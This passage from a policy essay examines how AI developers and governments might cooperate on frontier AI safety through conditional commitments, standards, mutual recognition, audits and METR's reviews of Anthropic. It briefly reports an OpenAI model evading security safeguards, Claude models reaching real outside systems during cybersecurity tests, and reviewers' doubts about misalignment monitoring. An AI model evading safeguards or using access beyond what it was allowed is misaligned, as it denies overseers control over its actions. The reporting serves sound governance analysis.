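Frontier developers are rivals more than trading partners, so the "traders" in an AI version would have to include their customers, insurers and suppliers of computing power. A record-keeper could tell them which developers had broken their safety promises and failed to put matters right. Insurers might refuse claims from customers who had not checked the record. This system would have little effect on a developer that gives away open-weight models, because people could still download them, and even less on one whose lead was so large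 that customers could not do without it.

### What developers promise about one another

Some frontier developers have made parts of their safety policies depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever others did, but it dropped this requirement in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

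In the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company makes three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have doubled the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
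- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

If even one competitor is close to such a model and has poor safeguards, neither promise to delay applies, which makes the promise to match competitors fragile in a large group. Suppose five competitors are close, and for each there is an independent 80% chance that Anthropic has strong evidence of good safety. The promise then has only a 33% chance of applying. Missing evidence has the same effect as bad conduct, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

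Anthropic would still have duties in that case. It plans to keep at least its present protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do, and the policy allows it to pause for other reasons. If it goes ahead largely because its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve. It must also explain publicly how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to encourage regulation.

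OpenAI's April 2025 update to its *Preparedness Framework* added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's requirements therefore stay in place if it isn't sure what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay lapse when the evidence is poor. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met.

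This clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite of the framework in August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company was still using the existing framework in September, when it classified Astra as its first model with critical cyber capability.

In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind (2025) similarly recommended some protections for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. It has revised the framework twice since then, most recently in April 2026, so the 2025 version is better evidence of its reasoning at the time than of its present policy. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April revision, finds that the framework still relies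 on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### Do these clauses help?

There is a good case for making such promises conditional. In the repeated game, a developer that will contribute whatever happens gives its rivals no reason to contribute. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives them a reason to be careful and to show it. That could matter a great deal in an assurance game. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

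That worry is justified, especially for clauses that let a company lower its safeguards. If OpenAI relaxed its requirements, a careless rival would lose some of the advantage it gained by skipping precautions, but much of the added danger would fall on the public, who had broken no promise. Penalizing the rival directly would make more sense.

How much one company's safeguards matter once a rival has none also depends on the type of danger. They probably matter little against misuse, which is mostly a weakest-link problem, but they still matter against loss of control. Suppose a reckless rival runs a 20% yearly risk of disaster. If another developer lets its own separate risk rise from 0.2% to 2%, the total rises from 20.2% to 21.6%. That adds 1.4 percentage points, nearly as much as the 1.8 points it would add if the rival were perfectly safe.

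Several companies could also relax their safeguards at the same time. On a safety scale from 0 to 10, three companies at 9 could all drop to 4 after a newcomer entered at 3, and each would still be more protective than the newcomer. Each might judge correctly that its own change added little risk, even though the three changes together added a lot. A fixed minimum that applies whatever rivals do would stop this decline, and so would a requirement to restore the old safeguards once the newcomer improved.

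As written, the conditions do more to protect the companies from being the only ones bound than to deter carelessness. None of the three companies threatens to withhold anything from a reckless rival. A neutral judge would help, and Anthropic suggests that independent bodies might review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards by voluntary means.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has more faith in leading by example. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices decided their choice, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, responsible conduct brings the company some private benefit, which lowers the cost *c* in the repeated game.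 But Amodei is an executive defending a strategy, and his account is most plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt easily.

Slowing down is a harder test. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on building stronger ones. Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors seem not to have expected the delay to be very costly, though the rise may have had other causes.

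OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its leaders responded to Amodei's essay the same day with their own, proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays show that a leading company can delay training for some weeks by itself. They are not yet evidence of reciprocity, since OpenAI acted after one of its models had evaded security safeguards, and Amodei described Anthropic's decision as proactive. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI adopted the 14-day wait and both companies then lengthened it.

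Rivals would also need to be able to tell whether others had matched their safeguards. According to Constantin's report, OpenAI's newest monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed, so a competitor has a strong incentive to use monitoring that needs less and call it comparable. Neither company could be sure whether the other was reciprocating or free riding unless they had agreed beforehand on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

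## Common standards and mutual recognition

Rivals can settle in advance what counts as an adequate safeguard by writing a standard. A standard describes how to do or measure something in enough detail for others to check whether it was followed. A company that promises to test its models "thoroughly" can decide for itself what that means. If a standard lists the tests, the number of attempts and the score at which extra safeguards become necessary, the company's rivals only have to check whether it followed the list, and they can compare its results with their own.

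Standards also make cooperation easier to join. A government with few AI specialists can copy a standard instead of writing its own rules, and a developer that sells in twenty countries saves a lot of work if they all accept the same tests.

### When matching others is worth the cost

These savings can turn a free-riding problem into one of coordination, in which each party wants to do what the others do. In the repeated game with twenty developers, a contribution costs a developer 1 and brings everyone 0.3, so a developer that contributes alone loses 0.7. Suppose that contributing now means following a common testing standard. A developer that follows it also saves 0.05 for each other developer that does the same, because they can share tools and evaluators and their customers have only one kind of report to understand. The table gives a developer's gain from following the standard instead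 of ignoring it:

| Others following the standard | Saving of 0.05 | Saving of 0.03 | Saving of 0.05, but a standard twice as demanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −1.40 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| 14 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.70 |
| 19 | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.45 |

With a saving of 0.05, the developers are in an assurance game. None of them wants to start alone, but if fifteen start together, the other five will want to join without being threatened.

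With a saving of 0.03, a developer does better by ignoring the standard even if all nineteen others follow it, so the free-riding problem remains. The same happens if the saving stays at 0.05 but the standard's cost and benefit both double. In this example, developers will follow a standard voluntarily only if it is at most about 36% more demanding than the original.

Coordination supports shallow standards better than deep ones. AI companies have good reason to report test results in the same format, because matching is useful and they care little which format is chosen. But a rule that everyone must delay training by two months would set a leading developer back two months, and it would gain almost nothing from following the same rule as its rivals.

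*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that companies tend to push for common rules once national ones diverge too far. It compares this with how nearly 200 countries came to adopt the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). This suggests cooperation could be broad, but not that it would be deep, because a company that is tired of conflicting rules may be just as happy with a lax common rule as with a strict one.

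### From draft to certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, run a joint committee on AI. In December 2023, the committee published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. ISO's voting members are national standards bodies, which can then adopt the text in their own countries. The Bureau of Indian Standards did so in July 2024, and its *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is identical to the original.

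An organisation that follows the ISO standard must assess the risks of its AI and, where a system could seriously affect people, the system's impact on them. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard, grouped under nine objectives. A company that wants a certificate hires a private certifier to audit it; ISO itself does not inspect anyone. The certificate typically lasts three years, with an annual check.

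Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, reports that Britain's accreditation service approved its first certifier for this standard in January 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google have certificates, though some cover only part of a company's AI work.

Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks. An auditor can confirm that such a framework exists without finding out whether the company's models are dangerous. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the certificate attests to a documented and audited process, not to the safety, lawfulness or fairness of any particular system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the standard also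 does not address whether staff understand the systems they manage.

An unsafe developer could therefore meet a management standard. It could record a serious risk, put someone in charge of it, decide that the risk was acceptable and release the model. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn of two common failures: companies may display a certificate without doing what it requires, or they may do what it requires without achieving the programme's aim. The unsafe developer above is an example of the second. Certificates are still of some use, because a company where nobody is responsible for incidents is unlikely to handle or report them well.

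Certificates are more useful if other countries accept them. Under mutual recognition, jurisdictions accept one another's tests or certificates under their own rules. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) runs such a system. Testing bodies review one another's work, and jurisdictions may not repeat a test that a product has already passed.

AI has nothing comparable yet. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a company complies with the EU's AI Act, and the EU has a separate standard for managing the quality of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Bologa expects companies to adopt both, which large ones can afford more easily than small ones.

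### What signing the EU's Code changes

The AI Act also places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, but it states many of them broadly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in more detail how to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

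Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, three of the leading Chinese developers, were not on the list.

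Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Signing the Code changes how a company shows that it complies, but not which legal duties it has. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signatories can rely on the Code as evidence, and that the Commission will focus on checking whether they follow it. A company that does not sign must report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. Meta, which declined to sign, may therefore have to make this comparison, and may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*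 (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories were expected to face smaller fines.

In Barrett's models, a party that stays out of an agreement avoids its duties, but a company that stays out of the Code is still bound by the Act, so it gains little from free riding. This may help explain why Google signed the Code but not the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, although the texts differ in many other ways. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but it would also remain bound by the Act.

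The arrangement works only because a government can enforce it. The AI Office, which supervises AI models for the Commission, could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). No body could enforce a worldwide code in this way. The method caused friction even within Europe, and Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

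The Code also leaves a good deal open to interpretation. Under its eighth commitment, a company must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that the system works. It must also give these people enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a full report on how to interpret this one commitment, appeared more than fifteen months after the Code. Until people agree on an interpretation, two companies could organise themselves very differently and both believe that they comply.

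### When governments run the same test

Government testers have found that even simple technical tests can give very different results, though such tests seem easier to interpret than a phrase such as "risk culture". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's new focus as the science behind AI evaluation.

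For the first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In one test, on school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet their results differed by more than five percentage points. When they shared their code and records, they found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and different rules for extracting the final answer. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

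The second test measured reading comprehension, including whether the model recognised when the text did not contain the answer to a question. This time the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports scores of 73.3% for the British team, 77.5% for the Singaporean and 82.7% for the American, which had spent extra time improving its instructions.

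Neither test concerned anything dangerous, but differences this large could decide whether a developer complied with an agreement. Suppose a test of dangerous ability produced the same three scores, and a score of 80% required extra safeguards. Only the American team's score would trigger them. If the three countries recognised one another's results, the developer could avoid the safeguards by going to the British team. The most lenient tester can then set the standard for everyone, so countries need to agree on methods before they accept one another's results.

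A second exercise, in February 2025, tested models in different languages. The third tested AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps, and found more ways for results to differ. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that participants used two AI models to judge whether agents had behaved safely in about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. One model disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and both were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages.

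In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, agents encountered faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but some failures may have been due more to the faults than to the agents' ability. UK AISI warns that too low a limit on how much text an agent can process could also hide what a more capable model can do, although doubling the limit in this exercise produced almost no extra successes.

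Besides the questions, a testing standard therefore needs rules for the instructions, the number of attempts, the limits on computing and the choice of judges. The common evaluation framework that governments and developers promised in Paris in November 2026 would have to settle all of these rules. But developers who know every detail can tune their models to the test. Testers could reduce this problem by publishing the method and keeping the questions secret.

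The teams in the first exercise resolved their differences by sharing their code and records. American and Chinese testers might find that much harder, especially if the test concerned cyberattacks. They could start with harmless tests, as the Network did, and learn how much their methods differ before anything important depends on the results.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes that an international body certify states and leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. Its closest model is civil aviation. ICAO, a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards, audits how well each state oversees its aviation industry and publishes the results. ICAO imposes no penalties itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States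 if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China accepts foreign crew licences if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Rival states can thus rely on the same minimum without inspecting every foreign airline themselves.

In one version of the proposal for AI, each state would license large training runs, the companies behind them and the data centres they use. A new International AI Organization would certify states after checking that they had the right laws and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those states. A small state without its own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

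The main attraction is that American regulators would examine American developers and Chinese regulators Chinese ones, so neither country would have to open its laboratories to the other. Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring a state to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and a government would have to go to some trouble to avoid them, whereas in the repeated game a threat may fail because nobody wants to carry out the punishment.

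Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if an important market left this stronger version of the agreement, others might follow, and the agreement could shrink to a much weaker one or collapse. They also acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A country can refuse to let an aircraft land, but it will struggle to keep out a model that people can copy and download.

Secrecy would also remain a problem. To decide how much computing power makes a training run dangerous, the organisation might need to know how efficient the newest training methods are. Trager and colleagues expect leading states to withhold some of this information. They also say the major powers' interests are more closely aligned in aviation and nuclear power than in AI. A government might try to use an AI organisation to learn what a rival's companies can do.

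Certifying a state also requires trust in its regulators. A government that sees its leading developer as a national asset could pass all the required laws and enforce them leniently. Accidents often expose poor aviation oversight, but a developer's poor safeguards may stay hidden until they cause serious harm. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds the aviation comparison most useful for incident reporting and observes that aviation accepts some failures and works hard to learn from each one. Nobody could rely on that method for a disaster from which the world might not recover.

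The proposal covers only civilian AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions in other countries. A state could therefore hold a valid certificate while running a military project that no foreign body had assessed.

Trager and colleagues support their case with aviation's safety record. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But aircraft and navigation also improved enormously over those 75 years, so it is hard to tell how much ICAO contributed. Their other example is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from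 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. As they note, trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure, so this may be another case where good compliance is little evidence of results.

### Slow standards and influential companies

Standards often take longer to write than AI models take to become outdated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The first European standard that gives companies a legal presumption of compliance with part of the Act was officially recognized only in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard covers quality management for high-risk systems and sets no tests for frontier models.

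The AI Office reviews the Code of Practice at least every two years. Since most estimates put open-weight models three to eight months behind the frontier, a new ability could become freely available long before the next scheduled review. Numerical thresholds become outdated just as easily. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example, licensing models trained with more than 10^24 calculations. Less than a year later, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 38 times that number. Trager and colleagues had expected the threshold to need adjusting, but someone needs the authority to adjust it.

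Cihon and colleagues recommend emphasising criteria that stay useful for a long time, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. But the long-lasting criteria are the easiest for a careless developer to meet, since it can send its staff on a course without making its models any safer. An agreement could instead require developers to pass whatever tests an expert body currently recommends, so that members would not have to renegotiate the agreement each time the tests changed. That would give the expert body considerable power, and companies would have a strong interest in influencing it.

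A few developers already have a lot of influence over technical standards for frontier AI, because they employ most of the people who know enough to write them. Their influence need not make the standards weaker. A company that already tests its models carefully may want a strict standard, since it would impose the same costs on careless rivals. But the company may also favour its own methods, which a small competitor may not be able to afford.

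One safeguard is to give other groups a vote. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable forestry, divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. Openness can also help. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more transparency in how European bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

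Even a strict and up-to-date standard achieves little if companies alone report whether they meet it. In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complain that the EU's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including reported computing power use and test results.

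## Reporting, audits and verification

Outsiders can check a company's declarations only if they see something the company did not choose to show them. Monitoring is any process that shows members how the others behave, and it includes self-reports. Verification is monitoring that does not rely on the other party's word. Rivals object least to methods that give outsiders little access, so agreements tend to start with those, although they require the most trust. The table goes from the least access to the most:

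| Method | What goes in | Who sees it | What it can detect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A company's own account of its rules and tests | Usually everyone | Missing policies and contradictions | The company leaves out or misreads bad results |
| Peer review | Visits and interviews by people from other companies | Members, sometimes only their executives | Poor practice that a specialist would recognise | Reviewers go easy on one another, or companies hide trade secrets from them |
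| Incident reporting | Accounts of failures and near misses | A regulator, the members or the public | Failures that somebody has noticed | Unnoticed and embarrassing incidents go missing |
| Independent audit | Internal documents, staff interviews and access to models | The auditor, with a summary for others | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support | The auditor depends on the company for access or pay |
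| Inspection | Visits to sites, with counts and samples | Inspectors and the governments they report to | False declarations about the sites they visit | Forbidden work happens somewhere else |
| Technical verification | Measurements from chips and data centres | Equipment that both sides trust, which reveals only a result | Undeclared computing and false claims about training | Someone tampers with the equipment or hides chips from it |

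In practice the methods depend on one another. An auditor usually starts from the company's self-report, and an inspector needs a declaration to compare with what is on the site.

### What companies report about themselves

The G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 as part of the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a self-reporting questionnaire for the process. Developers answer the same questions on seven subjects, including how they assess risks, protect their systems and respond to incidents. The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. Its analysis of the first 20 sets of answers, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025), found that tools for identifying AI-made content, such as watermarks, were still rare outside some large companies.

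Answers like these can show that a company has no policy on a subject, and rivals can copy good policies from them. They are much less useful for detecting broken promises, because a company that admits a weakness looks worse than one that conceals it, and a company with a lot to hide can decline to answer.

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored each company's publicly disclosed conduct against detailed criteria based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly above 50%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

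A zero in this study means that the company disclosed nothing relevant. The company may still protect its model weights well but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore measure how much the public can tell about each company's conduct, which could be better or worse than the scores suggest.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety plans that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. Its 65 criteria come from risk management in other safety-critical industries. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most plans set no numerical limit on risk and named no level of capability at which development would pause.

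These scores measure the quality of documents, and a company could follow a poor plan or ignore a good one. The criteria also require more than the Seoul text does, so a low score suggests that a company's commitment is shallow but doesn't prove that the company broke it.

### How nuclear operators rate one another

Competitors can judge a company's practices better than the public can, and sometimes they have a strong reason to. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear operators feared that another accident anywhere in the country could end the industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards and evaluates every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) is a history of INPO.

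INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced people from other operators, watches the staff at work, interviews them and compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but, as Rees describes, presents them to the operators' chief executives at a private meeting, so a badly run plant embarrasses its chief executive in front of the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

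INPO criticised Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the management to the company's board, and senior executives left. Rees's account suggests that peer pressure is much stronger when a regulator can close the plant. American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the following decades, but the regulator had also become stricter, so not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO.

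A disaster at one AI developer could bring public anger and harsh laws on all of them, so each has some stake in the others' safety. But AI developers compete more directly than most nuclear operators did in the 1980s, when those operators sold electricity in separate regional monopolies and lost little by showing one another how they worked. An OpenAI engineer who reviewed Google's safeguards could learn things of great value to OpenAI, and competition law can make rivals wary of sharing information. A shared institute could reduce this problem by employing its own permanent reviewers and looking only at safeguards. It would still need the backing of something like the nuclear industry's regulator.

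### Reporting failures

Incident reports require more candour than descriptions of policy, because the company has to admit that something went wrong. They also depend on how thoroughly the company searches for incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

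Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

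Preparing its files for an outsider led Anthropic to find the omission, which nobody outside the company could have noticed. An audit can therefore improve a self-report before the auditor reads anything.

Comparing developers by the number of incidents they report can also penalise the more careful one. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents. One searches carefully and reports eight, while the other hardly looks and reports two. The careful developer appears four times as dangerous, and if it loses customers, it has a reason to search less carefully. To avoid a similar problem in American aviation, NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects pilots' reports and removes their names. The regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. An AI agreement could similarly penalise developers for concealing an incident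 and be lenient with those that report one promptly.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An auditor with access to internal material can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR has done this with Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey with too few responses to show much, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

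The October review concerned misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

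If assessors judge a model safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, the next model needs a new assessment.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company has such a veto, the public may see only the reviews it is willing to have published.

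On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. In November the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could see much more than before, but readers had to take more of its judgement on trust.

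The two versions of Anthropic's August report show how much can depend on such access. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy counts a model that has doubled the pace of AI progress as "highly capable", which can trigger the company's promises to delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

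### Can the public trust the reviewer?

Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify. She thinks outside reviewers should first produce evidence, much as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Rival companies could then copy safeguards that work, and scientists who have less to gain from fast progress could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the reviewers, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

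Anthropic's redactions in November conflict with this proposal, but the company had a serious reason for them. Publishing a faster way to develop AI could speed up the race that the review was meant to make safer. One compromise would be to show the full evidence to several independent reviewers and publish their disagreements.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic itself says that evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

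METR's published criticism is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. But Gyges is right that its authority is limited. METR can tell the public that Anthropic's evidence is weak, but it can't make Anthropic delay a model. Its reviews would also be more useful to an agreement if they covered several rivals at once, because each company wants to know whether the others are holding back. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already taken part in a pilot of this, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI agents that the companies use internally.

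### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies promised to admit outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

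The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

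The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every required date without a completed audit. If the auditors only check whether a company follows its own internal standards, the company can also make the audit easy to pass by writing undemanding standards.

The membership is more impressive, because Google and Meta both signed after staying out of the Paris Call, so they don't object to outside auditors in principle. But no Chinese developer is a member, and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Hiring an auditor changes little for Anthropic, which was already working with METR and two other evaluators by October, but it would change a good deal for a company with no outside evaluators.

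The reliability of audits will depend a great deal on who chooses and pays the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), using factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

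The six companies could copy much of this by paying into a fund that assigns the auditors. But a model's danger is much harder to measure than smoke, so repeat measurements might settle fewer disputes. A binding law would also strengthen the auditors' position. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force.

### The treaty the Soviet Union broke in secret

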